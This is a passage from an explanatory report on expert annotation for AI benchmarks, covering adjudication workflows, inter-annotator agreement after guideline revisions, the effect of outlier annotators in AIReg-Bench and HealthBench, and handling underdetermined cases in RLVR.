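4. Measure agreement and return only the disputed examples to the experts.
5. Let a neutral expert settle any deadlock.

Experts label before they discuss because a discussion can hide ambiguities that the guideline should resolve. Returning only the disputed examples saves time, but any mistakes the experts share go uncorrected. The workflow also matches questions to each expert's exact specialty, since a cardiologist may not be qualified to judge a radiology question. Chen, Parker and colleagues say the workflow has been effective in practice, but they don't report agreement before and after using it.

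*Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (2023) reports that agreement on labels for financial reports rose after the researchers revised the guideline, although the annotators had also had more practice by then. In *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, two annotators who hadn't helped to write the guideline reached an agreement of 0.90 on logic and 0.78 on realism, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original annotators. The new annotators labelled only 30 examples, but their results suggest that other people could apply the guideline.

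Sometimes disagreement comes mainly from individual annotators. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts judged compliance with the EU's AI Act, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.651. It rose to 0.786 without two annotators who leaned in opposite directions. In HealthBench, removing outliers made almost no difference. Developers should check whether a few annotators cause most of the disagreement before they rewrite a guideline or replace an expert. Higher agreement after removing experts doesn't prove that the remaining ones were right.

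Some cases have no single correct label. *RuleSafe-VL* tells annotators not to force agreement on these and lets them mark them as underdetermined. In RLVR, developers could drop such questions or accept several answers, so that the policy doesn't lose reward for a defensible reading.
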